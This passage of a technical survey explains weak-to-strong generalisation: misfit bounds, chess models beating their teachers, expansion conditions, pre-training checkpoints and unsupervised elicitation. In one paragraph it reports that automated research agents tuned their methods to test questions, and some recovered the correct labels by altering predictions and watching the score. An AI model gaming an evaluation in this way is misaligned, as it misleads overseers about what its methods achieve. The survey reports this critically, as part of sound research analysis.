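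Xu, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition*, explain gains of this kind more generally. A supervisor trained on a different random sample would have made somewhat different mistakes. Its error therefore has two parts: a bias that all such supervisors share, and a variance that depends on the sample. They prove that, on average,

student's error ≤ supervisor's error − misfit + ε

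where the misfit measures how far the student's answers differ from the supervisor's. The term ε is zero if the student gives the average answer of all the supervisors that could have produced it. Suppose the supervisor's squared error is 0.4, of which 0.1 is bias and 0.3 is variance. In the ideal case, the student matches the average supervisor, its misfit is 0.3, and its error is 0.1.

A student usually learns from only one supervisor, so it can only approximate this average. Xu and colleagues prove, for one example with ridge regression, that a large enough student does approximate it. They describe the student as pre-trained, but their inequality holds whatever the student learned beforehand. They have not shown that ε is small for a language model, with or without pre-training.

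### Chess models that outplay their teachers

Learning from many supervisors at once is a more direct way to remove variance. In *Transcendence*, Edwin Zhang and colleagues trained transformers with 50 million parameters only on chess games from the website Lichess between players rated below a cap of 1000, 1300 or 1500. The models learned to predict the text of each game one character at a time. They were given no board, rules or ratings, so all their chess knowledge came from the players they were meant to outperform.

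After training, the models each played 300 games against Stockfish, a chess program, at three levels of difficulty. A model that failed to produce a legal move in five attempts lost the game. The models capped at 1000 and 1300 reached ratings of around 1500, but the model capped at 1500 did not exceed its cap.

These ratings depend on how the models choose their moves. A model gives each possible move a probability, and a setting called temperature controls how it chooses among them. At a temperature of 1, it picks moves at random with those probabilities, which is like letting a randomly chosen player make each move. Zhang and colleagues prove that such a model cannot outperform the best player it was trained on if all the players are equally likely to have labelled any given position. At a temperature near zero, the model almost always plays the most probable move, which amounts to a majority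 vote. If players find the best move 40% of the time and scatter their other choices over many alternatives, the best move wins the vote every time.

For the model capped at 1000, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised the share of moves that matched Stockfish's first choice from 23% to 30%. The average chance of winning after a move rose by only about two percentage points, but the gains were much larger in a few positions. This is consistent with the model avoiding the occasional serious mistakes that lose games for weaker players.

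Voting helps only if the players make different mistakes. Zhang and colleagues measured this diversity by how widely players' choices varied in positions that occurred more than 100 times. It was highest in the games capped at 1000 and lowest in those capped at 1500, which may be why the model trained on the 1500 games failed to beat its cap. They suggest that a 1000 player resembles a 1500 player who makes random errors, but that a 1500 player does not resemble a 2000 player who makes random errors. This explanation is plausible but not well tested, since there were only three datasets.

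Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, tested diversity more directly. They simulated experts who wrote about fictional people and places, and fine-tuned GPT-2 on the text. With 100 experts who each knew a random 20% of the facts and made different mistakes about the rest, the model answered more than 80% of questions correctly. It could also do well when the experts specialised, as long as they wrote mainly about what they knew. With enough specialists, accuracy was nearly perfect even when each knew only 1% of the facts. GPT-2 did have some prior knowledge, since it had learned English in pre-training, but it could not have known any of the facts.

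Voting among experts cannot produce an answer that none of them knows. Abreu and colleagues asked a larger pre-trained model, Llama 3.2, questions that required combining facts from two experts. It got 34% right, compared with 20% for a simple shortcut, and more than 60% right when it wrote out the intermediate step. The chess result has a similar limit. Zhang and colleagues point out that removing errors is not evidence that a model can find solutions beyond human experts.

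### Whether a good architecture counts as prior knowledge

Yao and colleagues accept that weak-to-strong generalisation is possible without pre-training, but only under specific assumptions. They argue that pre-training makes it reliable in large language models, because real tasks are complex and random initialisation often leaves the student stuck. They list papers by Moniri and Hassani and by Xu and colleagues among those that show pre-training is unnecessary, although one of Moniri and Hassani's results requires it and Xu and colleagues' student is nominally pre-trained.

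The reply has some merit in practice. None of the students in these results learned a language from weak labels alone. The chess models came closest to learning a complex skill from scratch, but they drew on a database of about a billion games. A language model with random weights would have to learn the language from its fine-tuning data, which is usually far too small for that.

The reply is less decisive in principle, because an architecture or a penalty also favours some answers over others before training begins. In Bayesian terms, ridge regression amounts to assuming in advance that the coefficients are probably small. Early stopping relies on the target being one of the functions that the network learns quickly. If the speeds in the random-feature example are reversed, so that the student learns the spurious part 20 times faster than the target, no stopping time brings its error below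 the supervisor's 0.1. Oh and colleagues' student likewise succeeds because its units can treat ν and −ν separately.

All these students therefore have a prior of some kind, and the disagreement is partly about whether it has to come from data. The source matters because a prior learned from data can contain facts about the world. A preference for simple functions or small coefficients can separate a regular pattern from irregular mistakes, but it contains no such facts, so it could not have corrected Falcon 7B's answer that John Wayne played Billy the Kid. A student without pre-training could learn the right name only from other labels, such as those from supervisors who knew the film.

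## Does naive fine-tuning copy the supervisor's errors?

How much a student needs its own knowledge depends on how many of its supervisor's mistakes it learns in training. Researchers have reached different conclusions about naive fine-tuning, but their results are compatible because they concern students that can learn different things. Somerstep and colleagues argue that naive fine-tuning mostly reproduces the supervisor's mistakes. In their Proposition 3.2, no number of weak labels brings the student's error to zero, and in their experiments naive fine-tuning often left GPT-3.5-Turbo less accurate than before. Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur prove in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2024) that naive fine-tuning removes a measurable part of the supervisor's error.

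### Misfit

Charikar and colleagues divide the strong model into two parts. A representation turns each input into a list of numbers and stays fixed. Fine-tuning then learns a function of those numbers, such as a weighted sum, as happens when developers train only a network's last layer. The functions the student can learn in this way form a convex set, meaning that any weighted average of two of them is also in the set. Naive fine-tuning picks the function in the set that comes closest to the weak labels, and the average squared difference that remains is the misfit. Theorem 1 in the paper is like Xu and colleagues' inequality, but without the extra error term:

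student's error ≤ supervisor's error − misfit

It holds if the target is itself in the set, a condition known as realisability.

A two-dimensional example shows why. Suppose each function is a point in a plane and its error is its squared distance from the target. Let the target be (1, 0) and the supervisor (1.2, 0.5), so the supervisor's error is 0.2² + 0.5² = 0.29. If the student can learn only points on the first axis, the nearest one to the supervisor is (1.2, 0). Its misfit with the supervisor is 0.5² = 0.25 and its error is 0.2² = 0.04, so the student's error is lower than the supervisor's by exactly the misfit. A student that could learn any point in the plane would copy the supervisor, so its error would also be 0.29.

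As with projection onto the convex hull, the lines from the student to the supervisor and to the target meet at an angle of at least 90 degrees. By Pythagoras' theorem, the supervisor's squared distance from the target is then at least the sum of the other two squared distances. The gain equals the misfit when the angle is exactly 90 degrees and exceeds it when the angle is wider. For example, if the student were limited to 1.1 along the axis, its error would be 0.01, although the theorem guarantees only that the error is at most 0.03.

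The 0.04 that remained in the first case is the supervisor's overshoot along the first axis, which the student copied in full. When the learnable set contains every weighted sum of the student's features, the student copies exactly the part of the supervisor's error that it can express. More labels do not change this, so the theorem does not support the idea that naive fine-tuning eventually finds the truth. Somerstep and colleagues' student can express any linear function, including the supervisor's, so only the penalty for moving away from the base model stops it from copying everything. The wide random-feature networks that Medvedev and colleagues studied need early stopping for a similar reason.

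The convex set in this theorem is much larger than the convex hull used by Somerstep and colleagues. It contains every function the student could be taught on top of its representation, including functions it has never used, while the hull contains only weighted averages of behaviours the student already has. With two concepts, the hull is a line segment, but the weighted sums of two features fill a plane. Realisability therefore requires less prior knowledge than the hull condition. If fine-tuning learns a weighted sum, the concept must be linearly readable from the student's representation, but it need not be one of the student's existing behaviours.

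### When disagreement is a loss

Charikar and colleagues assume that both models acquired their representations in pre-training, but their proof never uses this assumption. A network with random features would also qualify if some weighted sum of them gave the target. It is hard to find a set of features whose weighted sums include the target but not the supervisor's errors. Adding random features makes the sums more likely to include the target, but also more likely to include the errors. Pre-training could help with both problems by producing a fairly small set of features that suit the task, though the theorem does not show that it does.

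Without realisability, misfit can measure how much worse the student is than its supervisor. If the student is still restricted to the first axis and the supervisor stays at (1.2, 0.5), but the target moves to (1, 0.5), the supervisor's error is 0.04. The student still ends up at (1.2, 0) with a misfit of 0.25, but its error is 0.29. Developers can measure misfit without knowing any correct answers, but it is the same for both targets, so they can't use it to tell whether the student is avoiding its supervisor's mistakes or failing to learn something its supervisor gets right.

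A second theorem allows the target to lie slightly outside the learnable set, at a squared distance of ε. This weakens the guarantee by a term proportional to √ε, which shrinks more slowly than ε. When ε is 0.01, √ε is 0.1, enough to cancel a sizeable misfit. Another term accounts for the limited number of weak labels. It falls with the fourth root of that number, so halving the term takes 16 times as many labels.

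Simulations in the same paper show that the student's gain depends heavily on its pre-trained representation. Charikar and colleagues pre-trained a two-layer supervisor and an eight-layer student on ten related tasks, with 2,000 examples of each, and then tested them on 100 new tasks. The student's gain in accuracy almost exactly equalled its misfit. When they swapped the two networks' roles, the misfit matched the student's loss of accuracy instead. They then restored the original roles but cut pre-training to five tasks with 250 examples each. With less data, the eight-layer network learned a worse representation than the two-layer one and lost accuracy under weak supervision, despite being larger.

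The prediction was less accurate on real data. In one test, eight much smaller models each taught a pre-trained model of molecules to predict how readily a compound dissolves in fat. For all eight supervisors, the student's error was higher than predicted (the supervisor's error minus the misfit), by between 0.04 and 0.17. The student with the lowest predicted error, 0.90, still had the lowest actual error, 1.07.

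These results cover numerical predictions scored by squared error. *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (Mulgund and Pabbaraju, 2025) extends them to classification, which is closer to most language-model experiments. It also relaxes the requirement that the student's functions form a convex set by letting the student combine k strong models, which adds an error term that vanishes as k grows.

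### Mistakes that conflict with nearby answers

A student capable of reproducing its supervisor's mistakes may still avoid them if it tends to treat similar inputs alike. Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024), in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, illustrate this with a crude supervisor for film reviews. It labels a review positive if "incredible" occurs more often than "horrible", negative if the reverse is true, and otherwise gives no label. A review that calls watching the film "an incredible burden" wrongly gets a positive label, while a paraphrase with "a horrible burden" correctly gets a negative one. A student that gives paraphrases the same answer cannot match both labels, and if most labels are correct, the easiest way to fit most of them is to get both reviews right.

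Two conditions make this precise. The first, expansion, concerns the data. Within each class, any large enough group of correctly labelled inputs must have many neighbours among the wrongly labelled ones. With an expansion of c = 0.9, a group containing 80% of the correctly labelled inputs has neighbours that make up at least 72% of the wrongly labelled ones. The second condition, robustness, concerns the student, which must give most inputs the same answer as their neighbours. If the supervisor mislabels a share α of the class, then the main bound is

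student's error ≤ disagreement + α(1 − 3c/2) + (2α/(1 − 2α)) × non-robust share

where the disagreement is how often the student departs from the weak labels, and the non-robust share is how often its answer changes between neighbours. Suppose 20% of the labels are wrong, c is 0.8, and a fully robust student disagrees with 20% of the labels. Its error is then at most 0.2 − 0.04, or 16%, so it must have corrected some mistakes. Without expansion, the bound would be 40%. A student that copied every label would have no disagreement, but it would also give different answers to neighbouring inputs, and so it would fail the robustness condition.

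The proof applies to any student that meets its conditions, whether or not it is pre-trained. In practice, though, a student needs some way to tell which reviews are similar, and the experiment suggests that pre-training is a good way to provide it. Lang and colleagues gave the same weak labels to two students. One was a bag-of-words classifier, which counts words and has no pre-training. The other was a linear classifier on top of SentenceBERT, a pre-trained model that converts text into numbers reflecting its meaning. The table shows accuracy on different groups of test reviews.

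| Test reviews | Supervisor | Bag-of-words student | SentenceBERT student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative, supervisor gives a label (4%) | 89.5% | 89.5% | 95.5% |
| Positive, supervisor gives a label (2%) | 67.1% | 67.1% | 69.1% |
| Negative, no label (46%) | – | 100.0% | 85.8% |
| Positive, no label (48%) | – | 0.0% | 74.9% |
| All reviews | – | 50.1% | 81.8% |

The bag-of-words student copied its supervisor exactly and labelled all other reviews negative. It had the capacity to do better, since it reached 84.9% when trained on correct labels, but a rule about two words fits the weak labels perfectly and is easy for it to learn. This is some of the clearest evidence that a student's ability to represent a task is not enough to avoid copying its supervisor's errors. The comparison does not isolate the effect of pre-training, because the two students also process text differently, and a penalty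 on large weights might have led the bag-of-words student to use more of the vocabulary.

The SentenceBERT student corrected some kinds of mistake better than others. On positive reviews it gained two points, which was less than the variation between training runs. Lang and colleagues had estimated the expansion by generating paraphrases, and found 0.85 for negative reviews but only 0.50 for positive ones. From these figures their theory predicted correction on negative reviews but not on positive ones. They left the robustness term out of the calculation, so the agreement between prediction and result shows that expansion is informative but does not confirm the guarantee.

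### Inputs that are easy in one way and hard in another

Lang and colleagues' conditions describe when correct labels can spread to inputs that the supervisor gets wrong. Shin, Cooper and Sala (2024), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through the Data-Centric Lens*, identify the inputs that make this possible. As in Oh and colleagues' model, these overlapping inputs contain both an easy feature, which both models can use, and a hard one, which only the student can use. The supervisor is fairly accurate when an easy feature is present and unreliable otherwise, so the student can learn the hard features from the overlapping inputs. Shin and colleagues conclude that the amount of useful data depends on the number of overlapping inputs, not the size of the dataset. If 5% of 10,000 weakly labelled inputs overlap, the student has 500 to learn the hard features from.

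Their theory does not assume pre-training either, and one of their tests used logistic regression, a linear classifier. They hid the hard features from the supervisor, gave the student 100 inputs with only easy features and 100 with only hard ones, and then added inputs with both, five at a time. Most of the improvement came on test inputs with only hard features. On inputs with only easy features, the student was at first less accurate than its supervisor because of the bad labels on other inputs, but it caught up as the overlap grew.

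For language models, Shin and colleagues used Qwen1.5 0.5B to supervise Llama 3 8B, training only a linear classifier on the larger model's activations. Nobody knows which features in a text are easy or hard, so they estimated which inputs contained both (the overlap). They treated inputs on which the supervisor had low confidence as hard-only, then looked for high-confidence inputs with similar representations. Across 19 datasets, students generally improved as the estimated overlap rose, from sometimes doing worse than the supervisor to approaching the strong ceiling. Part of this improvement may come from more accurate training labels, because selecting for overlap also removes hard-only inputs, which have the worst labels.

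### Errors that language models copy

Copying also depends on how long training lasts. Medvedev and colleagues' random-feature students end up copying their supervisors if training never stops, and Burns and colleagues saw a similar pattern in language models. When the student was much larger than its supervisor, its accuracy often rose and then fell well before it had seen every training example once. No example had been repeated, so the student was apparently learning the kinds of errors its supervisor makes rather than memorising particular examples through repetition. Burns and colleagues measured the damage by using correct labels to stop training when accuracy peaked, which developers without correct labels could not do. This raised the performance gap recovered by about 5 percentage points in reward modelling. On the language tasks, the gain was 15 points over training to the end and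 10 points over stopping when the student best fitted held-out weak labels.

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* measured how often students gave the same answer as their supervisors. Under naive fine-tuning, agreement was consistently high and often exceeded the supervisor's accuracy, which is only possible if the student copies some mistakes. Suppose the supervisor is right on 70% of questions and the student agrees with it on 85%. Even if the student agrees with every correct answer, it must also copy mistakes on 15% of questions, which is half of the supervisor's mistakes. The student can still be more accurate than its supervisor. If it gets every other question right, its accuracy is 85%.

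Larger students agreed with the supervisor's errors less than smaller students did, even though they had more capacity to imitate it and the training objective rewarded imitation. This counts against the simple view that more capacity leads to more copying. But the larger students in these experiments had also used more compute in pre-training, so we cannot use the trend to separate the effect of size from that of prior knowledge. Optimisation may also contribute to the trend. Burns et al. and Lang et al. both cite Stanton et al., who found that networks often fail to match another network's predictions even when they have the capacity to do so.

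The added confidence term works mainly by reducing this copying. It replaces each weak label with a mixture:

training label = (1 − a) × weak label + a × student's own answer

The student's answer here is rounded to yes (1) or no (0), and its weight in the label, a, rises during the first fifth of training to 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others. If a has reached 0.75, the supervisor gives "yes" a probability of 0.8 and a large student leans towards "no", the label is 0.25 × 0.8 + 0.75 × 0 = 0.2, so training pushes the student towards "no". Even if the supervisor were certain of "yes", the label would be only 0.25, which still favours "no".

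With this term, students agreed with their supervisors' mistakes much less often, and in a few cases they matched the correct answers more closely than the labels they had trained on. For the pairs with the largest gaps, the advantage of using correct rather than weak labels to decide when to stop training fell from about 15 points to about 5. The method depends on the student's early answers being better than the labels, at least where the two conflict, and pre-training makes that more likely. In a student with random starting weights, the same term would reinforce answers that came from chance or the first weak labels. The rounding threshold is also set using the knowledge that half of the correct answers are "yes".

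Burns and colleagues also tried restraining the student in other ways. They tried stronger penalties on large weights, randomly switching off units, updating only a small number of added weights, and loss functions designed for noisy labels, but found no significant improvement. Training only on labels the supervisor was confident about helped when the labels were around 60% accurate, but not when they were 70% to 80% accurate. Misfit theory suggests one reason, which is that a restriction helps only if it rules out the supervisor's errors while still letting the student learn the target, and a general penalty on learning does not single out those errors.

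### Attempts to improve on naive fine-tuning

The research group EleutherAI repeated the language experiments with open models, again using Qwen1.5 0.5B to supervise Llama 3 8B. The student beat its supervisor on 21 of the 25 datasets, and on the other four every model was almost perfect. The standard procedure included the confidence term and used weak labels to decide when to stop training, so it was not purely naive fine-tuning. However, the confidence term made little difference at this scale. Training with it did better than ordinary training on 16 of the 21 datasets, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.135).

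EleutherAI then tried to reduce copying by relying more on what the student already represented. In one experiment, a trained student relabelled its own training data, and a fresh copy of the model learned from the new labels. Even if the copy reproduced those labels perfectly, it should do no worse than the first student. Two rounds of this did not consistently improve results. The team also trained simple probes on Llama's activations and used them to replace the weak labels or to discard the 10% that looked most doubtful. This usually gave worse results than ordinary weak supervision, sometimes much worse.

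The group suggests that ordinary weak-to-strong training may already elicit nearly everything the strong model knows about these tasks. Several methods failed, but that is only modest evidence for this view, since they all started from the same weak labels and could have inherited the same errors.

The automated search by Wen and colleagues shows how large the room for improvement can be on a different task. Its agents scored 0.97 on chat preferences, against 0.23 for the human researchers, at a cost of about $18,000. The agents could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked, which in effect let them tune their methods to the test questions. Some worked out the correct labels by changing individual predictions and watching the score. The best method's scores in mathematics and coding are therefore better evidence, although the researchers retuned its settings for each dataset.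 Anthropic has since used Claude to search for training methods that reduce failures such as deception and sycophancy.

Several of the agents' methods try to work out which weak labels are wrong before training on them, and they differ in how much they use the student's own knowledge. One, which scored 0.78 on chat preferences, has four steps:

1. Ask the strong base model which reply is better, using several prompts and both orders of the replies.
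2. Estimate how likely each weak label is to be wrong, from signals such as the supervisor's confidence and the strong model's preference.
3. Combine the two by Bayes' rule into a corrected label.
4. Train the student on the corrected labels, use its predictions to improve the estimates, and repeat.

Another method scored 0.93. It searches the strong model's activations for a direction that gives consistent answers when the two replies are swapped, and uses the weak labels to decide which end of that direction means "better". A method that starts with the supervisor's most confident labels and adds the rest later, without directly using the strong model's knowledge, scored 0.68. These results suggest that the student's prior knowledge helps find mistakes, but they come from a few methods and one dataset, and the student was pre-trained in every case.

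In the trial on Claude Sonnet 4, the method that scored 0.78 produced a result no better than noise. Wen and colleagues attribute this to the first step, where the base model's preferences between replies were too weak to correct many labels. They suspect they elicited those preferences badly, since they only asked the model to choose between "A" and "B" and did not let it reason first.

### Which errors survive

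Naive fine-tuning can correct some of a supervisor's errors and copy others, often in the same training run. A student tends to avoid an error that it cannot express, that conflicts with correct labels on inputs the student treats as similar, or that it learns more slowly than the target, if training stops before it learns the error. It tends to copy an error that is simple, consistent and easy to express in its own features, especially if training is long. The student's size alone does not determine whether it copies an error, because size can make both the target and the error easier to learn.

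Falcon 7B's claim that John Wayne played Billy the Kid is hard to correct in any of these ways. A large language model can easily express the claim. If Falcon gives the same answer to every paraphrase of the question, no similar question has a correct label that conflicts with it. Stopping training early might keep a student from learning the wrong name, but could not teach it the right one. A mistaken label on a film review is easier to correct because other reviews in the training data can reveal the mistake.

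This helps reconcile Somerstep and colleagues' results with the more optimistic ones. Their students were fairly accurate to begin with and learned to write whole answers, in which many errors were isolated factual mistakes or faulty steps in a solution. The language tasks on which students gained most were mainly yes-or-no classifications, where thousands of labels all relate to a single concept. Even there, nearly all the students that corrected their supervisors had been pre-trained, which could have made the target quicker to learn, the errors harder to express, or similar inputs easier to recognise.

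## What happens when pre-training is varied or the concept is missing

Nearly all the language models that corrected their supervisors had finished pre-training, so their success doesn't show how much pre-training they needed. Yao and colleagues tested this more directly, using two open models whose developers had saved copies, called checkpoints, at intervals during pre-training. They used checkpoints from different stages as students and trained them all on the same weak labels.

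### Students from different stages of pre-training

The students were 154 checkpoints of Pythia-6.9B and 317 of OLMo-7B, which each have about seven billion parameters. The supervisor was a smaller pre-trained model from the same family, with about one billion parameters. The students learned to pick the better of two replies, judged by helpfulness in one dataset and harmlessness in the other. Each student trained for one pass over 4,000 weakly labelled examples, and Yao and colleagues averaged the results over five random seeds.

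In both families and on both datasets, the earliest checkpoints failed to beat the supervisor, later ones succeeded, and accuracy eventually levelled off and fluctuated. Roughly the first 15 Pythia checkpoints failed, but these cover less than 3% of pre-training, because Pythia's developers saved 11 checkpoints in the first 512 training steps and then one every 1,000 steps, up to step 143,000.

The first Pythia checkpoint has random weights, so the series includes a student with no pre-training. According to the main text, training adjusted only a linear head, in effect a linear probe on the network's activations, though the appendix says only that the models were fine-tuned. If only the head was trained, the student could not learn a concept missing from its activations, however good the labels were. Its failure shows that random features are a poor basis for judging chatbot replies. A student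 free to adjust all its weights might have done better, although 4,000 examples are far too few to learn a language from.

Freezing the network also rules out one way weak labels can help, because fine-tuning on them can make the correct answers easier to read from the model's activations. Burns and colleagues fine-tuned whole models on weak labels and then trained a linear probe on the result, using correct labels. The probe's average accuracy was 78%, compared with 72% for a probe on the original base model. But Burns and colleagues saw much the same trends when they trained only linear heads on pre-trained models as when they fine-tuned whole models. The frozen design is therefore a reasonable shortcut for late checkpoints, but it is least informative for early ones, where the student has the most to learn.

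### Separating weak supervision from general ability

An early pre-training checkpoint performs worse than a later one whatever labels it is trained on. To show that pre-training helps a student overcome weak labels in particular, we also need the strong ceiling at each checkpoint, which is the student's performance when trained on ground-truth labels.

Suppose the supervisor is 60% accurate. One checkpoint of the student gets 62% after training on weak labels and 64% after training on correct ones. A later checkpoint gets 66% and 72%. The student's accuracy with weak labels has risen by four points, but the performance gap recovered is 0.5 both times, so the student has become no better at making up for its supervisor's errors. An earlier checkpoint might get 56% with weak labels and 58% with correct ones. The weak labels lowered its accuracy by only two points, and it would not have beaten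 its supervisor even with correct labels.

Although Yao and colleagues trained strong ceilings, their plots compare the student only with its supervisor. The results show that a barely pre-trained student does not beat a pre-trained supervisor on these tasks, but not whether weak labels were the obstacle.

Yao and colleagues partly fill this gap with another set of measurements. They trained linear probes on each checkpoint's last-layer activations, using correct labels, and compared the probes' accuracy with that of the weakly supervised students. They also compared the students' accuracy with the checkpoint's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text. The table covers the first 50 checkpoints. R² is the share of the variation in student accuracy that a straight-line relationship accounts for. Rank correlation measures only whether checkpoints that do better on one measure also do better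 on the other. Because lower loss is better, the table omits the minus sign from the rank correlation for loss.

| Student and data | R², probe | R², loss | Rank correlation, probe | Rank correlation, loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, harmlessness | 0.90 | 0.26 | 0.76 | 0.62 |
| Pythia, helpfulness | 0.66 | 0.37 | 0.60 | 0.51 |
| OLMo, harmlessness | 0.56 | 0.35 | 0.39 | 0.47 |
| OLMo, helpfulness | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.66 | 0.49 |

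The evidence that linear readability predicts success better than loss is clearest for Pythia on the harmlessness data. For OLMo the evidence is mixed, because loss does equally well on one dataset by R² and better on the other by rank correlation. R² can also understate how well loss predicts success, because loss usually falls steeply at the start of pre-training and slowly afterwards. A straight line may therefore fit badly even if loss orders the checkpoints well.

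The correlation with the probes is not very surprising, because a linear probe trained on correct labels is almost the same as the strong ceiling for a student with a frozen network and a linear head. The R² of 0.90 therefore mainly shows that weak labels work better on checkpoints where correct labels also work better. Both measures also rise early in pre-training, and any two quantities that rise together will be correlated. A more convincing test would compare models that had the same amount of pre-training but differed in how well a linear probe could read the concept.

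### Sharp transition or gradual improvement

The paper's abstract describes weak-to-strong generalisation as emerging through a "phase transition", a term from physics for an abrupt change such as freezing, while the main text describes accuracy that "progressively improves". The second description is safer because success here means exceeding the supervisor's accuracy, and even accuracy that rises smoothly would pass that threshold at some point. The uneven spacing of Pythia's checkpoints also affects how steep the rise looks, because the first 512 steps take up almost as much space as the next 11,000 in a plot by checkpoint number.

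Yao and colleagues attribute the later plateau to errors in the weak labels, as in their theorem. But the accuracy of their linear probes, which were trained on correct labels, also levels off and fluctuates. The plateau may instead mean that further pre-training stopped adding much that was useful for these two tasks. Neither task involves mathematics or coding, where the relevant abilities might take much longer to appear.

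In a small simulation by Charikar and colleagues, a student with too little pre-training did worse than its supervisor, which is consistent with the checkpoint study. Together, the two results make it likely that a pre-trained supervisor is hard to outperform unless the student has also had a reasonable amount of pre-training. They provide little evidence about the case where neither model is pre-trained, which is the case that most of the theories without pre-training describe.

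### Predicting the outcome from the two models' features

A student's success also depends on what its supervisor has learned. Xue, Li and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, kept the student fixed and varied the supervisor. Their theory treats fine-tuning as fitting a weighted sum of fixed features, and it divides each model's features into a main part, which behaves consistently from one sample to another, and a remainder that affects training but hardly matters on new inputs. Their main theorem is approximately

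gap = |P_s(I − P_w)y|² / n

The gap is the average squared difference between the student's predictions and the strong ceiling's, and y is the list of n correct answers. P_w keeps the part of the answers that the supervisor can express with its main features, so (I − P_w)y is the part it misses. P_s then keeps whatever the student could have expressed of that missed part, so the student falls short of its ceiling to the extent that the supervisor left out something the student could have learned.

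In one of their examples, the correct answer y has variance 1, and the student has a feature equal to y. The supervisor's main feature mixes y with unrelated noise, and its best prediction is 0.6 × y plus noise with variance 0.24. The supervisor's squared error is therefore 0.4² + 0.24 = 0.4. The student can express the supervisor's underestimate but not the noise, so it learns 0.6 × y and has a squared error of 0.4² = 0.16. This happens even though the student uses its many irrelevant features to fit the weak labels almost perfectly during training.

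In the same example, the concept is missing if the student's main features are unrelated to y. The student then learns nothing useful and has an error of 1, far worse than its supervisor's 0.4. But the strong ceiling also has an error of 1, so the gap in the theorem is zero. A small gap is therefore a good result only if the student would do well with correct labels.

The formula contains the correct answers, which developers would not have. Xue and colleagues therefore use only the size of P_s(I − P_w), which gives the largest possible gap for answers of a given overall size. They tested this measure on three students: a pre-trained model of molecules with 150 small supervisors, a text-embedding model with 22, and the language model Qwen-7B with 28. They fine-tuned all of Qwen-7B, which the theory does not cover. In all three settings, the measure tracked the student's error closely, and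 better than the supervisor's size did. Some small supervisors taught the molecule model better than larger ones, probably because they had more pre-training.

These experiments vary the supervisor's pre-training but never the student's. Awano and Suzuki similarly point out that several theories of this kind take the quality of the student's features as given, without explaining where it comes from.

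### Making a concept more salient

A model may have learned a concept but rarely use it. Burns and colleagues call a concept salient if the model represents it in a way that is easy to bring out, though they leave a precise definition to future work. Five-example prompts worked well with their largest models, which suggests that many of the language tasks were highly salient to those models.

They also tried to increase salience directly in reward modelling, where naive fine-tuning usually recovered only about 10% of the performance gap. Before training the student on weak labels, they trained it to predict the conversations and all the candidate replies, without showing it which replies people had preferred. This recovered roughly 10 to 20 percentage points more of the gap. When they also used correct labels to stop training at the best moment, recovery reached 30% to 40%.

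In this experiment the strong ceiling got the same extra training, which is a control that the checkpoint curves lack. The ceiling improved, but the weakly supervised student still recovered a larger share of the gap, even measured against the better ceiling. So extra learning from unlabelled text can help with weak supervision in particular. However, people or stronger models had written some of the replies, so the student may have learned what a good reply looks like from the text itself.

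The same concern applies on a much larger scale to the pre-training text, which probably contained close matches for many of the test questions. Burns and colleagues call this pre-training leakage. They suspect it inflates the results of prompting more than those of fine-tuning, because prompts work best when the model has seen similar text.

Their image experiment avoids this problem. AlexNet supervised two vision models that had already learned visual features with DINO, a method that trains on images without labels. The models then learned a linear classifier from AlexNet's labels for 40,000 ImageNet images.

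| Student | Supervisor's accuracy | Student's accuracy | Strong ceiling | Performance gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 56.6% | 60.7% | 63.7% | 0.58 |
| ViT-B/8 | 56.6% | 64.2% | 74.9% | 0.42 |

The stronger student gained more points but recovered a smaller share of its larger gap. Burns and colleagues did not include a randomly initialised student with the same architecture, so the experiment shows that pre-training without labels can help but not that the student needed it.

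### Elicitation without any labels

If pre-training supplies both the knowledge and the salience, weak labels might not be needed at all. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, tested this with a method called internal coherence maximisation. It searches for a set of labels that fit together according to the model itself, and then fine-tunes the model on them. Each candidate set gets a score:

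score = α × mutual predictability − number of contradictions

Mutual predictability is high when the model can confidently predict each label from all the others. A contradiction might be two different answers to the same sum, both labelled correct. α balances the two terms. The second term mainly prevents trivial solutions, since a set in which every label is "true" would also be very predictable.

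The search starts with about eight random labels. It repeatedly picks an example, gives it the model's most probable label given the other labels, repairs any contradictions, and keeps the change if the score improves. It occasionally keeps a change that lowers the score, to avoid getting stuck at a local optimum.

The method was almost as accurate as training on correct labels. With Llama 3 base models, it scored 77.0% against 78.1% at checking solutions to school mathematics problems, and 90.9% against 92.0% at recognising common misconceptions. On a dataset where the model had to pick the more helpful and harmless reply, it scored 68.0%, compared with 65.5% for training on human annotators' labels. Prompting without examples was often no better than guessing on these tasks. The models therefore had a great deal of knowledge that a simple prompt did not bring out, and the method could recover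 most of it without outside answers.

In another test, the models had to judge which of two blog posts was by a man. Human annotators were right 60% of the time, and the method reached about 80%, the same as training on correct labels. Wen and colleagues also used the method on a larger scale to train a version of Claude 4 Sonnet as an assistant, which scored about as well on average as one trained with production-quality human labels. This assistant did better on chat and safety and worse on mathematics and coding.

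The method's labels were also more useful than their accuracy would suggest. Wen and colleagues compared them with equally accurate labels whose mistakes were random, putting both sets in long prompts, and the model's own labels worked better every time. In the theories from earlier sections, random errors are the easiest to remove, but removing them takes many examples, and these prompts held at most a few hundred. Wen and colleagues suspect the model's labels worked better because they matched its own understanding of the task.

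Leakage may have helped here too, since the test questions were public and nobody outside Meta could check whether Llama's pre-training text included them. Wen and colleagues point out that the data for the Claude experiment was certainly not in Claude's pre-training text.

The method depends completely on pre-training, because a model with random weights would provide no useful information about which labels fit together. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) makes this dependence explicit by treating the pre-trained model as a prior over sets of answers. It argues that a pre-trained model is the best prior available in practice, because it has learned from the largest sample of data.

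Much of the search procedure may be unnecessary. *Eliciting Base Models with Simple Unsupervised Techniques* (Shrivastava, Qi et al., 2026) compared simpler methods on the same datasets. In one, the model labels some examples, its labels go into the next prompt, and the process repeats. These labels were about as accurate as those from the full search and took much less computation.

### When the wanted concept is not the salient one

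Wen and colleagues also designed a task on which their method should fail. They imagined a person who likes poems about the sun, and built pairs of poems in which only one contained the word "sun". They told the model only to judge which poem was better. The method did no better than guessing.

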